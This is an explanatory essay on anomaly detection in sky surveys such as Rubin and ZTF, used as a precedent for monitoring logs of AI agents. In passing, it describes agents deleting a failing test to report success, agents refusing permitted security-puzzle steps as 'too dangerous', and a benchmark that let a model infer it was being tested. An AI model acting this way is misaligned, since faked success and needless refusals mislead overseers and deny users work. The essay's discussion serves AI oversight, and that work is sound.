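# Anomaly detection in sky surveys as a precedent for monitoring deployed AI systems

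## What do a sky survey's alerts and an AI system's logs have in common?

Anomaly detection means searching a large body of data for items that are unlike the rest. Banks use it to look for fraud, and engineers use it to look for machines about to fail. Astronomers use it on sky surveys, in which a telescope repeatedly photographs large parts of the sky, because the surveys now record far more changes than people can look at. Most of the changes have familiar causes, but a few may come from kinds of object that nobody has seen before. Some of those fade within days, so someone has to pick them out quickly.

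Companies that run AI systems have a similar problem. When a language model works as an agent, using tools and taking many steps without a person's input, each session produces a log, and a large developer accumulates millions of them. Nearly all show ordinary work. The developer wants to find the few in which the system did something harmful, or something nobody had thought to look for, but its staff can read only a small fraction of the logs.

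### From an exposure to a spectrum

A supernova, or exploding star, is a transient, an object whose brightness changes over minutes to years. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs a new region of sky every 40 seconds, and each image reaches a data centre in California within seconds, according to the observatory's February 2026 announcement of its first public alerts. Software there subtracts a template, which combines earlier images of the same region taken through the same colour filter. Stars and galaxies that have not changed cancel out. If a supernova has appeared in a distant galaxy since those earlier images were taken, it remains as a point of light in the difference image.

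The subtraction never cancels perfectly, and the software needs a threshold for what counts as a detection. Astronomers state it in sigma, the standard deviation of the random noise, and five sigma is the customary choice. *The Zwicky Transient Facility* (2019), which describes a survey (ZTF for short) at Palomar Observatory in California, gives the survey's reach in these terms: in a 30-second exposure the five-sigma limit lies at magnitude 20.5, roughly 600,000 times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye. Purely random noise with a bell-curve distribution rises that high about once in 3.5 million independent tries. That sounds safe, but Rubin's camera has 3.2 billion pixels. If each pixel were an independent try, noise alone would cross the line some 900 times in every exposure. (Neighbouring pixels share some of their noise, so the true figure is lower.)

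Each detection that passes some initial quality filters then triggers an alert, a data packet recording that a source at that point in the sky has brightened or dimmed. According to *Alert Production with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2026), a draft technical paper by the observatory's team, each Rubin packet holds the new measurement, measurements at the same position from the previous 12 months, and small cutouts of the new image, the template and the difference image. ZTF's packets are much the same but hold only 30 days of history. Rubin sends its alerts within two minutes of the exposure, while ZTF takes about 20 minutes.

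The surveys do little filtering themselves. Patterson, Bellm and colleagues (2019), in *The Zwicky Transient Facility Alert Distribution System*, explain that ZTF sends out every source above the threshold, whether it is probably a transient, a variable star or an asteroid, so that each group of scientists can select for its own purposes. Software services called brokers receive the alerts, add information from astronomical catalogues, filter them and pass them on. Seven brokers receive Rubin's full stream and two more receive part of it. A filter can be as simple as Rubin Observatory's example, which passes an alert if the object is brighter than 21st magnitude, was first detected less than six days ago and has two previous detections.

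If our supernova passes such a filter, an astronomer or an automated scheduler may request a spectrum, which spreads the object's light by wavelength. The pattern of bright and dark lines shows which chemical elements are present and how fast they are moving, which is usually enough to identify the type of object. ZTF has a dedicated instrument for this on another telescope at Palomar. Spectra take far more telescope time per object than survey images do, so only a small share of candidates get one.

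### How many alerts

On a full night ZTF produces between 600,000 and 1.2 million alerts of about 60 kilobytes each. Patterson and colleagues compare this with a database that had been collecting machine-readable alerts from other projects since April 2014 and held about 2.2 million in total, roughly two nights of ZTF alerts. They expected the bottleneck to move from distributing discoveries to isolating the interesting ones.

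Rubin issued 800,000 alerts on 24 February 2026, its first night of public alerts, and expects eventually to produce up to seven million a night. That first night was not typical. Rubin Observatory's *2026-02-27 Early Operations Update* (2026) explains that the team spent that week taking hundreds of repeated exposures of three chosen fields to test the whole system at full scale. Those fields already had templates to subtract from the new images. Most of the sky did not, so exposures there could not produce alerts.

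On 21 May the team enlarged the area covered by templates more than tenfold, to 1,444 square degrees in the best-covered filter and 25 in the worst, according to Rubin Observatory's *Observations*. The whole sky is about 41,000 square degrees. The ten-year survey officially began on 30 June, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). In November a fault in the camera's cooling system closed the telescope for eleven nights. It reopened on 26 November, and Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) lists 23,301 good detections from 17 processed exposures, or about 1,400 per exposure. Seven million a night, spread over the planned thousand or so exposures, would mean about 7,000 per exposure. One short night after a repair is weak evidence of a trend, but as of late 2026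 the seven million figure is still a forecast.

Brokers have had to prepare for larger alert volumes. The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026), from a meeting on fast-changing astronomical events, reports that one system, Kowalski, reached its limits at about a million alerts a night. Its designers' new system, BOOM, is built for 10 to 20 times that volume.

### From a request to a reviewer

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a program that keeps failing a test. The model receives the request and the developer's standing instructions. It writes out some reasoning and calls a tool, perhaps to run a command. The result comes back as new input, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the agent delivers an answer. The surrounding code logs each step. The full record of one session, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory.

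What a log contains depends on who set up the logging. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that approaches differ in whether they capture whole runs, single calls to a model or tool, or messages between agents. Only some logs include the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions it held when it acted. Timestamps and model names are stored in fixed fields, but the main content, such as the user's request and the model's output, is mostly free text. Wang and colleagues also caution that a detailed log is not always sufficient evidence for a claim about behaviour.

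A monitor then goes through the stored trajectories and flags some for review. It may be a few lines of code that look for certain words, or a language model with written instructions, and it may run while the agent is working or afterwards. OpenAI runs such a monitor on its own coding agents. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and programs divide the work. Most of the researchers are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their worked example uses 1,247 trajectories from four models attempting computer-security puzzles. The models scored lower than expected. The researchers read a sample by hand and found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous". They then searched all the logs for phrases such as "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed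 many others because the models worded them differently.

The two pipelines don't match exactly. A trajectory is closer to a raw exposure than to an alert, because it exists whether or not anything happened, while an alert exists only if software has compared an image with a template and found a difference. The counterpart of the alert is the monitor's flag. The template has no simple equivalent, since two sessions on the same task can differ in every line and both be normal. Trajectories can also be very long. In one set of tests, Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, or roughly ten million characters.

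### Unusual, real, important

People who work with either kind of data have to judge separately whether an item is unusual, whether it is real, and whether it matters.

An anomaly is an item unlike the rest of the data. An out-of-distribution item is unlike the data used to train a system or to measure its normal behaviour. For example, a supernova is not an anomaly in a survey that has found thousands of them, but it is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on variable stars. Algorithms such as the Isolation Forest and the autoencoder give each item an anomaly score, a number that measures how unlike the rest it is.

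A high anomaly score may come from an artefact, which is a detection that the instrument or the software produced with no corresponding event in the sky. Cosmic rays striking the camera and slight misalignments between image and template both cause artefacts. According to *Alert Production with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, artefacts may outnumber real sources among raw detections by about ten to one. A cosmic-ray hit looks nothing like a star, so a detector that searches for the unusual will tend to rank it high. Surveys therefore give each detection a separate reliability score, from a classifier trained to tell real sources from false ones. Some brokers check again. ALeRCE, for example, sorts Rubin's alerts into five classes, one of which is "bogus" (*A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates*, 2026).

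Software can also create artefacts from real detections. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) used Rubin alerts from eleven nights in July and October 2026 to look for asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth's. Asteroids move, so the first step is to link detections from the same night into short tracks. Of 273,406 tracks involving known objects, 208,468 joined detections of different objects. Requiring a third detection removed all but 12 of these false tracks, but only 12 of the 81 genuine tracks of near-Earth asteroids had one.

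AI logs have artefacts too. An agent may fail a task because the test computer lacked a program it needed. The log will show a "command not found" error, and a careless reader may mistake the failure for incompetence. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that some error messages had exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". The model could have inferred from this that it was being tested, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

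Whether an item matters depends on what someone wants to know. Fink, one of the brokers, has a filter for transients with no visible host galaxy, which are rare because most exploding stars are inside galaxies. *Hostless extragalactic transients in Fink* (2026) describes how the Rubin version discards alerts that match certain catalogues and fits a straight line to each object's successive positions to catch asteroids. The filter produced three candidates from the early Rubin alerts. Each could be far from any galaxy or inside one too faint to see, and the difference may matter a great deal to an astronomer. In AI logs, how unusual a behavior is can be a poor guide to how important it is. An agent that answers in rhyme is unusual but harmless. Deleting a failing test in order to report success is serious, yet it isn't an anomaly if many agents do it.

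### Counting hits and misses

The asteroid search also provides real figures for the terms that describe any detector. The table shows the results of digest2, the program astronomers use to decide which moving objects to follow up as possible near-Earth asteroids. The table covers only tracks of known objects, with falsely joined tracks already removed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
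| Near-Earth asteroids | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Other objects | 69 | 64,788 | 64,857 |
| Total | 126 | 64,812 | 64,938 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are target events, here 81 out of 64,938, or about 0.12%. Recall, which astronomers call completeness, is the share of target events that the detector flags: 57 out of 81, or 70%. Precision, which they call purity, is the share of flagged items that are target events: 57 out of 126, or 45%. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary items that the detector wrongly flags: 69 out of 64,857, or about 0.11%. So even when a detector wrongly flags only about one in 940 ordinary items, more than half of its flags can be wrong.

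A new classifier in the same study, called pneo, flagged 56 of the 81 near-Earth tracks and only 17 others. Its recall is almost the same as digest2's, but its precision is higher, at 77%. Higher precision matters because people can examine only a limited number of flagged items in a given time, a limit called the review budget. Astronomers would have had to check 126 tracks on digest2's list, compared with 73 on pneo's.

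### Known kinds and unknown kinds

Both programs search for a kind of object that astronomers understand well. Astronomers know how near-Earth asteroids move and roughly how many there are, and pneo uses this knowledge to estimate the probability that each track belongs to one. Its designers can check these probabilities against known objects. In Rubin data from July 2025, pneo predicted 399 near-Earth tracks among the known objects, and there were 393. It also gave high probabilities to seven near-Earth asteroids whose Rubin detections nobody had submitted to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for such observations. Other observers first reported four of them 11 to 16 days later.

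None of this works for a kind of object that nobody has described, because there are no examples to train on and no expected number to check against. Searches for such objects usually describe what is ordinary and rank everything else by how much it differs. Some searches fall in between. Fink's, for example, specifies one odd property, the missing galaxy, and leaves open what the object is. AI monitors vary in the same way. A monitor instructed to find refusals is a search for a known kind of behavior. Dubois and colleagues suggest broadening this search by letting the language model sort trajectories into categories that include "other", with an explanation, to reveal new patterns.

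It is much harder to measure how well an open-ended search performs. The table above can list 24 missed tracks only because astronomers had already catalogued the orbits of those asteroids from other observations. No such catalogue exists for an unknown kind of transient, or for a kind of AI behaviour that no one has thought of, so we can't count how many the search missed.

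## How do astronomers' algorithms score how unusual an object is?

An algorithm can compare objects only if they are described in the same terms, and alerts don't describe them that way. One supernova may have five measurements from the past month and another sixty, taken on different nights and through different filters. Most searches therefore start by converting each object's data into a fixed-length list of numbers, in which each position always has the same meaning. A second program then gives each list an anomaly score. Much of this work uses one of two methods, the Isolation Forest or the autoencoder.

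### From a light curve to a list of numbers

A light curve is the record of an object's brightness over time. Suppose a supernova's light curve in green light starts at magnitude 20.4, and the two latest readings, two days apart, are 20.1 and 19.5. (Brighter objects have smaller magnitudes.) The supernova has brightened by 0.9 magnitudes in all and is now brightening by 0.3 magnitudes a day. A reading in red light from the same night as the last green one gives 19.6, so the colour (the green magnitude minus the red one) is −0.1. The centre of the nearest galaxy is three arcseconds away, or a twelve-hundredth of a degree. Astronomers can now describe the supernova with the list (0.9, 0.3, −0.1, 3), and they call each entry a feature.

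Real feature lists are longer. In *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)*, Iskandarli, Lintott and colleagues (2026) describe each object with 22 features supplied by Lasair, one of the brokers. These include the brightest and faintest magnitudes, running averages over 2, 8 and 28 days, and the size and distance of the host galaxy. The host matters because some rare transients occur in characteristic places. A tidal disruption event, in which a black hole tears a star apart, should appear at the centre of a galaxy, while two merging neutron stars may have drifted far outside theirs. The Fink broker computes 26 features and passes them to an Isolation Forest, according to *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026).

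Feature definitions often guard against bad data. In *Finding radio transients with anomaly detection and active learning*, Andersson, Lintott and colleagues (2024) measure amplitude as half the difference between the median of the brightest 5% of readings and the median of the faintest 5%. This means one faulty reading has little effect on the amplitude of a long light curve. They also rescale every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a feature that runs into the thousands would outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1 in any calculation of distance between objects.

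Summarising a light curve as a list of features discards information. A curve with two peaks, for example, can have the same amplitude, rate of rise and colour as a curve with one. If no feature on the list depends on the number of peaks, an algorithm that uses only the list cannot tell the two curves apart.

### Isolation Forest

Most earlier methods first built a profile of normal data and then looked for items that did not fit it. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed measuring instead how easily random cuts separate an item from the rest. The algorithm builds a "tree" of cuts as follows:

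1. Draw a random sample of objects, commonly 256.
2. Pick one feature at random, and a random value between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample.
3. Put the objects below that value in one group and the others in a second group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside each group until every object is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, commonly eight cuts.

An object's path length, h(x), is the number of cuts from the start to where the object ends up. Unusual objects tend to have short paths. For example, if five objects have a single feature, the rate of rise, with values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, the first cut falls at random between 0.1 and 2.0. It has an 84% chance of landing between 0.4 and 2.0, which isolates the object at 2.0 immediately. The object at 0.3 has neighbours on both sides, so it needs at least two cuts.

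For a single feature, the average path length has an exact formula, which *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) explains geometrically. Each gap between neighbouring values contributes its width divided by the distance from the object to the gap's far end. For the object at 2.0, the four gaps contribute about 0.05, 0.06, 0.06 and 1, which add up to an average of 1.17 cuts. The object at 0.3 needs 3.44 cuts on average. Nobody has an exact formula for several features, so the program builds many trees, each from a new random sample, and takes the mean path length.

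It then converts the mean path length, E[h(x)], into a score:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

Here n is the number of objects in each sample, and c(n) is roughly the expected path length for a typical object in a random tree of that size. It equals 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c is 12.24 − 1.99, or about 10.25. An object with a mean path of 4 then scores 2^(−4/10.25), or about 0.76. One with a mean path of 12 scores about 0.44, and one whose mean path equals c scores exactly 0.5. Very short paths give scores near 1, but the scores are not probabilities.

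An object's mean path can reach 12 even though each tree stops after eight cuts, because the algorithm adds a correction for objects that are still grouped together. *Why Are You Weird?* (2021) explains this correction. If eleven objects remain in a group after eight cuts, isolating each one would take about four more cuts on average, so each gets a path length of about 12. The limit saves computing time and loses little useful information, because the search is for objects with short paths.

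The method takes little enough computation to use on very large surveys. Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024), in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, applied it to about 67 million ZTF light curves, each described by 54 features. They used 100 trees, each built from 256 objects, so fewer than one light curve in 2,600 went into building the forest that scored them all. But the top of the ranking depends partly on chance. The researchers ran the forest three times with different random choices, checked the 100 highest-scoring objects from each run by hand, and found 11, 48 and 22 artefacts. Averaging over more trees would make the ranking steadier.

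The straight cuts also bias the scores. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, tested the algorithm on artificial data with two features and two dense clusters, centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0). Points near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data, were scored as fairly ordinary. Each cut splits the data on one feature, so the many cuts through the clusters also extend across the empty corners, and an object there takes more cuts to isolate. In a survey, a transient with the colour of one common type and the rate of rise of another could therefore pass as normal. To correct this, Hariri and colleagues cut at random angles.

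The choice of objects used to build the trees also affects what the algorithm treats as ordinary. Astronomers usually build the trees from the same data they want to search. *Anomaly Detection to identify Transients in LSST Time Series Data* (Crispim Romao, Croon and Godines, 2025) instead used only simulated Rubin light curves of stars with constant brightness. The forest then scored 98% of other constant stars as normal and 71% of RR Lyrae stars, which pulsate, as anomalous. It scored only about 45% of gravitational lensing events as anomalous. In these events, a massive object passes in front of a star and briefly magnifies its light. Some of them happened while the simulated telescope was pointed elsewhere, so their light curves contained no signal. Scores were unreliable for light curves with fewer than about 20 observations, and constant stars often looked anomalous.

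### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. One half, the encoder, compresses the input into a few numbers in a narrow middle layer, and the other half, the decoder, approximates the original from those numbers. The middle layer is too small to hold a full copy, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training data. For example, if supernovae that brighten slowly also tend to fade slowly, a single number can represent both rates.

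A transient that rises slowly and then fades in a day breaks this pattern, so the network will probably reconstruct it poorly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, often calculated as the mean of the squared differences between the network's input and output. Suppose the two rates, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.8 and 0.2, and the network returns 0.6 and 0.5. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, so the error is 0.065. For a typical object with rates of 0.5 and 0.5, the network might return 0.49 and 0.52, an error of 0.00025. An autoencoder can catch odd combinations of features even when no single feature is extreme. An Isolation Forest may miss these combinations because it cuts along one feature at a time.

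Reconstruction error can overstate or understate how unusual an object is. Random noise has no pattern to compress, so a noisy record of an ordinary object can get a high score. A very flexible network may rebuild unfamiliar objects well and so give them low scores. Andersson and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which the flexibility of neural networks made them less suitable than simpler models for spotting anomalies in real time.

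The few numbers in the middle layer are a description of the object that the network has learned from the data, and they can also replace a list of features chosen by hand. Villar and colleagues (2021), whom Iskandarli and colleagues credit with strong results on rare transients, trained an autoencoder on 1% of about 1.1 million simulated Rubin transients. They then encoded every light curve as ten numbers and ran an Isolation Forest on those numbers to find outliers. After strict cuts on the score and its uncertainty, about 95% of the remaining objects belonged to the rarer types. That figure excludes active galactic nuclei (galaxy centres where a black hole is pulling in gas), which dominated the list whenever the researchers included them.

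Villar and colleagues also found that the few common Type Ia supernovae still ranked in the top 1% all had badly wrong distance estimates. Typically the supernova was nearby but the data placed it very far away, so its calculated luminosity was enormous. Using a learned description did not prevent these data errors from affecting the ranking.

Whether learned descriptions work better than raw data depends on the task, but some direct evidence favours them. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) compared the two on spectra of planets around other stars, and every outlier-search method tested did better on the autoencoder's compressed numbers than on the raw spectra. But learning a description takes a lot of data. Andersson and colleagues had about 9,000 radio light curves and chose their features by hand, partly because a network can have thousands of internal values to fit.

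### The Anomaly Hunter for Alerts

Iskandarli and colleagues built three autoencoders to see whether different descriptions of the same alerts would reveal different anomalies. They trained and tested the models on about 5,300 ZTF objects that astronomers had identified from spectra. More than 95% were supernovae of the common types, which the researchers treated as normal. The other 186, which they called exotic, included superluminous supernovae, tidal disruption events and active galactic nuclei. Active galactic nuclei are common in the sky and count as exotic here only because the data set consists mostly of supernovae.

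The features network received the 22 numbers from Lasair and compressed them to eight. The image network received the three small cutouts that come with each alert. The light-curve network received the brightness in two filters at 176 points, one every two days from 50 days before the peak to 300 days after it. Each network was tested on its own set of objects kept out of training, and the researchers examined the ten with the highest reconstruction error.

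| | Features | Images | Light curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exotic objects in the test set | 43 | 10 | 12 |
| Exotic objects in the top ten | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall of exotic objects | 2.3% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Highest recall possible with ten places | 23% | 100% | 83% |
| Precision in the top ten, by the researchers' wider definition | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Objects flagged in 25 days of live alerts | 206 | 127 | 359 |

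The image network and the features network each found exactly one exotic object. The image network's recall is more than four times higher only because it had fewer exotic objects to find. Finding one exotic object in ten picks is also weak evidence of skill. In the test sets for images and light curves, which held roughly 280 and 300 objects, ten objects picked at random would include at least one exotic object about a third of the time.

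The researchers' wider definition of an anomaly makes precision look much better. Besides exotic objects, it includes objects labelled as supernovae that have something odd about them, such as a strange light curve, no visible host galaxy or a wrong database entry for the host. Of the seven anomalies in the features network's top ten, one was an active galactic nucleus and six were supernovae of ordinary types with missing, wrong or unclear host galaxies, or with a wrong label from Sherlock, a program that classifies transients by matching them to catalogues. Counting only exotic objects would lower the precision from 70% to 10%.

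The wider definition has some merit, because a wrong host galaxy can spoil later calculations and the people who maintain the database want to know about it. But someone looking for a new kind of explosion would regard most of these flags as artefacts, since the supernova is ordinary and only its database entry is strange.

The light-curve network's 60% has a different weakness, which is that two of its six anomalies counted because of their host galaxies, and the network had no information about host galaxies. One was a supernova far from its host, and the other was a supernova with no detected host. The network must have ranked them highly for some other reason. The other four anomalies include a supernova with two peaks and an object that was still getting brighter after several years, which no normal supernova does.

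None of the 30 objects appeared in more than one top ten, but the networks had different test sets, so many objects could not have appeared in two lists. The live alerts allow a fairer comparison. Iskandarli and colleagues set each network's threshold at the lowest reconstruction error among the true anomalies in its top ten, and then scored ZTF alerts from 1 to 25 December 2025. Together, the networks flagged about 660 different objects. The features network shared 11 objects with the image network and 16 with the light-curve network, while the image and light-curve networks shared 6. Only one object, an active galactic nucleus, was flagged by all three.

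The lists also contained different kinds of objects. The features network gave its highest scores to objects that brightened or faded at extreme rates, many of them poorly measured. The image network mostly flagged transients with faint or missing host galaxies, and some noisy images. The light-curve network flagged objects with flat light curves, isolated spikes or second peaks. Its list included 42 cataclysmic variables (stars that flare as they pull gas from a companion), compared with 2 on the image network's list.

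Precision on the live alerts was 65% for features, 47% for images and 97% for light curves. These figures depend heavily on Sherlock's labels, which are sometimes wrong. Any object that Sherlock did not label a supernova counted as an anomaly, and such objects made up about 60% of the light-curve network's flags. The researchers treat the live figures only as indicative. They inspected 313 objects with supernova labels and recommended 175 for follow-up, including 87 with top priority, mostly because their brightness had been changing for years. Astronomers had not yet taken the spectra needed to identify them. Many of the 87 lie at the positions of known cataclysmic variables or other catalogued sources, so at least some will turn out to be known objects.

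The team had also tried a single network that took in all three kinds of data, but it had to discard about half of each night's alerts because they lacked at least one kind.

### Choosing what to measure

In their radio survey, Andersson and colleagues also found that the choice of features was crucial, while switching between two algorithms made only a minor difference. They compared an Isolation Forest with the Local Outlier Factor, which measures how sparse an object's surroundings are relative to those of its nearest neighbours. Their 8,874 light curves included 168 transients and variable sources that volunteers had found and an astronomer had checked. When the researchers plotted the sources using just two standard measures of variability, many of the 168 sat among the ordinary ones.

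Even one extra number can change a ranking. Semenikhin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell artefacts from real objects and added its output to their 54 features. The artefacts in the top 100 fell from 11, 48 and 22 in the three runs to 10, 34 and 14. (Other methods instead re-rank the candidates after each judgement by an expert.)

Features can also reflect things unrelated to the objects. Andersson and colleagues' light curves grouped mainly by the patch of sky they came from, because the telescope had visited some patches more than 50 times and one only six times. An object from a rarely visited patch could look unusual just because of the telescope's schedule. The researchers note that a live system would compare each source only with others in the same patch.

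Ranking AI trajectories by how unusual they are requires the same choice. One option is to represent each session by a text embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A session in a rare language or on an obscure subject would then stand out, but the earlier example of an agent deleting a failing test to report success might not, because the deletion takes up one line in a long session of otherwise ordinary programming.

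Another option is to go through the agent's tool calls and count the commands it ran, the files it changed and the errors it met. These counts are close to the astronomers' lists of features, and they would pick out an agent stuck in a loop that runs the same command 400 times. They would barely reflect deleting the test, which would only add one to the number of changed files.

A sequence of actions also preserves their order. "Test fails, delete file, test passes, report success" is suspicious, while the same steps in another order may not be. An autoencoder trained on ordinary sequences might reconstruct it badly. This works only if the labels are specific enough. If "delete file" covers both deleting a test and deleting a leftover temporary file, the sequence may look like routine tidying. Someone would have to decide beforehand to give test deletion its own label, so the search would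 no longer be fully open-ended.

Trajectories would probably also group by circumstance, as the radio light curves did. Customers may give their agents different tools or log different details, and sessions from an uncommon setup would score high whatever the agent did. Comparing sessions only within the same setup should reduce this problem, but small customers may have too few sessions to define what is normal. A developer could also run several detectors, as Iskandarli and colleagues did, to cover more kinds of oddity. Their three lists barely overlapped, though, so each detector added nearly its full number of flags for people to review.

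## How many of the objects a survey flags turn out to matter?

The share of flagged objects that turn out to matter ranges across searches from less than one in a hundred to four in five. Much of that variation comes from what each team counted as interesting and how much ordinary material it had removed before running the detector.

### Fink's first year

Since 25 January 2023, the Fink broker has sent astronomers the ten strangest ZTF alerts of each night. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its first year of results. Fink calculates features separately for green and red light and runs a separate Isolation Forest on each set. An object measured in both colours gets the more anomalous of its two scores. An object seen only in red can therefore make the list, but neither forest can detect an odd colour, because that requires both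 sets of measurements.

Each of the ten alerts arrives on Slack and Telegram with an image, the light curve, the anomaly score and the number of times the object has been in the top ten over the past 90 days. In the first year, the astronomers who checked them identified 33 supernovae, 30 of which nobody had reported before, and nine new dwarf novae. Spectra confirm only two of the 33 supernovae, and the other identifications rest mainly on the shapes of the light curves.

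A few of the finds are rare. One supernova, SN 2023mtp, had a smaller outburst about two and a half months before the main explosion. No single type of supernova matches all four of its spectra, and none of 228,016 simulated explosions fits its light curve well. On its first night, the detector also picked out a pair of stars in which one draws helium from the other. It is only the third reliably classified system of its kind, although an observer in Japan had spotted an earlier outburst on 5 January. The team took 46 spectra of it over five nights with one telescope and one more with an 11-metre telescope in South Africa. The other two finds are a young star dimmed by passing dust and a small star with repeated flares.

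The finds total 45 objects: 33 supernovae, nine dwarf novae and three other stars. A list of ten objects a night has at most 3,650 places in a year, so the finds would fill about 1.2% of them. That percentage isn't the detector's precision, because the same object can take a place on many nights and ZTF doesn't observe every night, so the list held fewer than 3,650 different objects. The 45 are also only the finds that the team chose to write up. To calculate precision, someone would have to judge every object on the list.

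### Supernovae in the template

Twenty-nine of the 33 supernovae had faded long before Fink flagged them. Most had exploded in 2018, while ZTF was taking the images for its templates, so the templates included their light.

For example, suppose a galaxy gives off 100 units of light and a supernova in it adds 40 on the night of the template image. Once the supernova has faded, every new image shows 100 units. Subtracting the template's 140 leaves −40, so the software issues an alert for a change that happened years ago. The difference is the same on every later visit, so the light curve is almost flat. Ordinary transients and variable stars don't have light curves like that, so the forest ranks the object highly.

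Pruzhinskaya and colleagues reasonably count these 29 as both discoveries and contaminants. The explosions were real and previously unreported, and some have good measurements from their first days that help in studying how stars explode. But the detector ranked them highly because of a fault in the template, and by the time it found them, it was too late to take a spectrum. Only four of the 33 supernovae were still in progress when they were found.

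### ALeRCE and ANTARES

Perez-Carrasco (2023), in *Alert Classification for the ALeRCE Broker System*, reports a search in which people judged every object on a fixed list. ALeRCE's existing classifier had sorted 506,451 ZTF light curves into 15 kinds, such as Type Ia supernovae and eclipsing binary stars. The team took the ten objects with the highest anomaly scores from each kind, and twelve astronomers examined all 150:

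- 7 were interesting (4.7%)
- 31 had faulty data
- 21 were in the wrong broad group
- 91 were nothing special

Three of the seven are confirmed: a tidal disruption event, a gravitational lensing event and a supernova that brightened a second time. Other astronomers had already identified the first two. The remaining four needed more observations. The yield was highest among transients, at four in 40. It was one in 60 among stars that vary periodically, and for 24 of those 60 the software had calculated the wrong period.

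ALeRCE's team had also tried to remove supernovae caught in the template, using their negative differences to identify them. This worked for the 40 objects the classifier called transients, none of which had faulty data. But the filter did not apply to the 50 objects labelled irregular variables, and seven of those were such supernovae. The same rule would probably have made Fink's nightly list cleaner but removed 29 of its 33 supernovae.

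*Anomaly Detection and Approximate Similarity Searches of Transients in Real-time Data Streams* (Aleo, Engel and colleagues, 2024) reports the ANTARES broker's best-known number, 325 transients from 2018 to 2021 that were missing from public catalogues. The team found them through similarity searches and visual inspection, not with its anomaly detector. It built a reference set of 5,472 likely transients and looked up the eight nearest matches to each one that had a spectrum, which turned up 84 of the new transients. The team found the other 241 by looking through all the remaining unreported objects by eye, which was possible only because the set was small.

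The anomaly detector is a separate program, trained on labelled supernovae to distinguish rare types from common ones. Aleo and colleagues tested it on 455 supernovae, 52 of them rare types. It flagged 29, and 15 of those were rare. The 29 highest-scoring objects from an Isolation Forest included only seven rare ones, and many of the rest were normal supernovae that looked bright because they were nearby.

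Experts then re-examined all 455 objects and also counted supernovae with odd light curves or unusual host galaxies as anomalies. By this wider definition, 26 of the 29 flagged objects were anomalies, and precision rose from 52% to 90%. The experts changed 16 verdicts from normal to anomalous, 11 of them for flagged objects. Aleo and colleagues argue that eight of those 11 had the wrong type in the public database. The experts may also have been more likely to judge an object anomalous if they knew the detector had flagged it.

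In two months of live alerts in 2023, the detector processed about 1,200 objects and flagged 45. Of these, 21 were transients with spectra, and the team judged 17 of them (81%) to be anomalies. If none of the other 24 were anomalies, the share of all flagged objects would be 38%.

These shares are far higher than ALeRCE's partly because earlier screening had removed most stars, asteroids and active galaxies. Rare types made up 11% of the test set, so even random picks would have found some. ANTARES also has an older Isolation Forest filter with far less of this screening. About two-thirds of the objects it flags are contaminants, and most of the rest are normal Type Ia supernovae.

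Filtering first also loses some anomalies. ANTARES's detector needs data on the host galaxy, and 30% of the candidate supernovae for the reference set were excluded because the software could not match them to a host. Many of the missing hosts are probably faint galaxies, where superluminous supernovae, one of the rare types, tend to occur.

A search for active galaxies whose central activity has switched on or off falls at the low end of the range. *Searching for Changing-state AGNs in Massive Data Sets* describes how an autoencoder and an Isolation Forest picked out 8,809 anomalies from 230,451 active galaxies. Most of the anomalies had faulty data, and 75 were promising candidates.

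| Search | Flagged objects judged | Interesting | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active galaxies | 8,809 | 75 | 0.9% | A possible change of state |
| ALeRCE | 150 | 7 | 4.7% | A kind missing from the classifier's list, or an odd member of a known kind |
| ANTARES, live alerts | 21 | 17 | 81% | A rarer type of transient, an odd light curve or an unusual host |

### Asteroids, moving stars and faulty pixels

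When Fink's detector was new, many of the objects it flagged were asteroids, most of them already known. An asteroid moves, so it usually causes only one alert at any given position. Fink now scores an object only once it has at least four measurements in one filter, and asteroids have largely disappeared from the list. But the rule also delays everything else. ZTF's public survey returns to each part of the sky about every two nights, so a new object needs roughly six days to collect four measurements. A transient that fades faster than that may never get a score.

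Some nearby stars also cause alerts because they have moved since ZTF made its template. The subtraction no longer cancels them, and they set off a new alert each time the telescope returns. One star, G 260-1, reached Fink's top ten under two catalogue numbers. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues don't describe a specific fix, though a broker could check each position against a catalogue of fast-moving stars.

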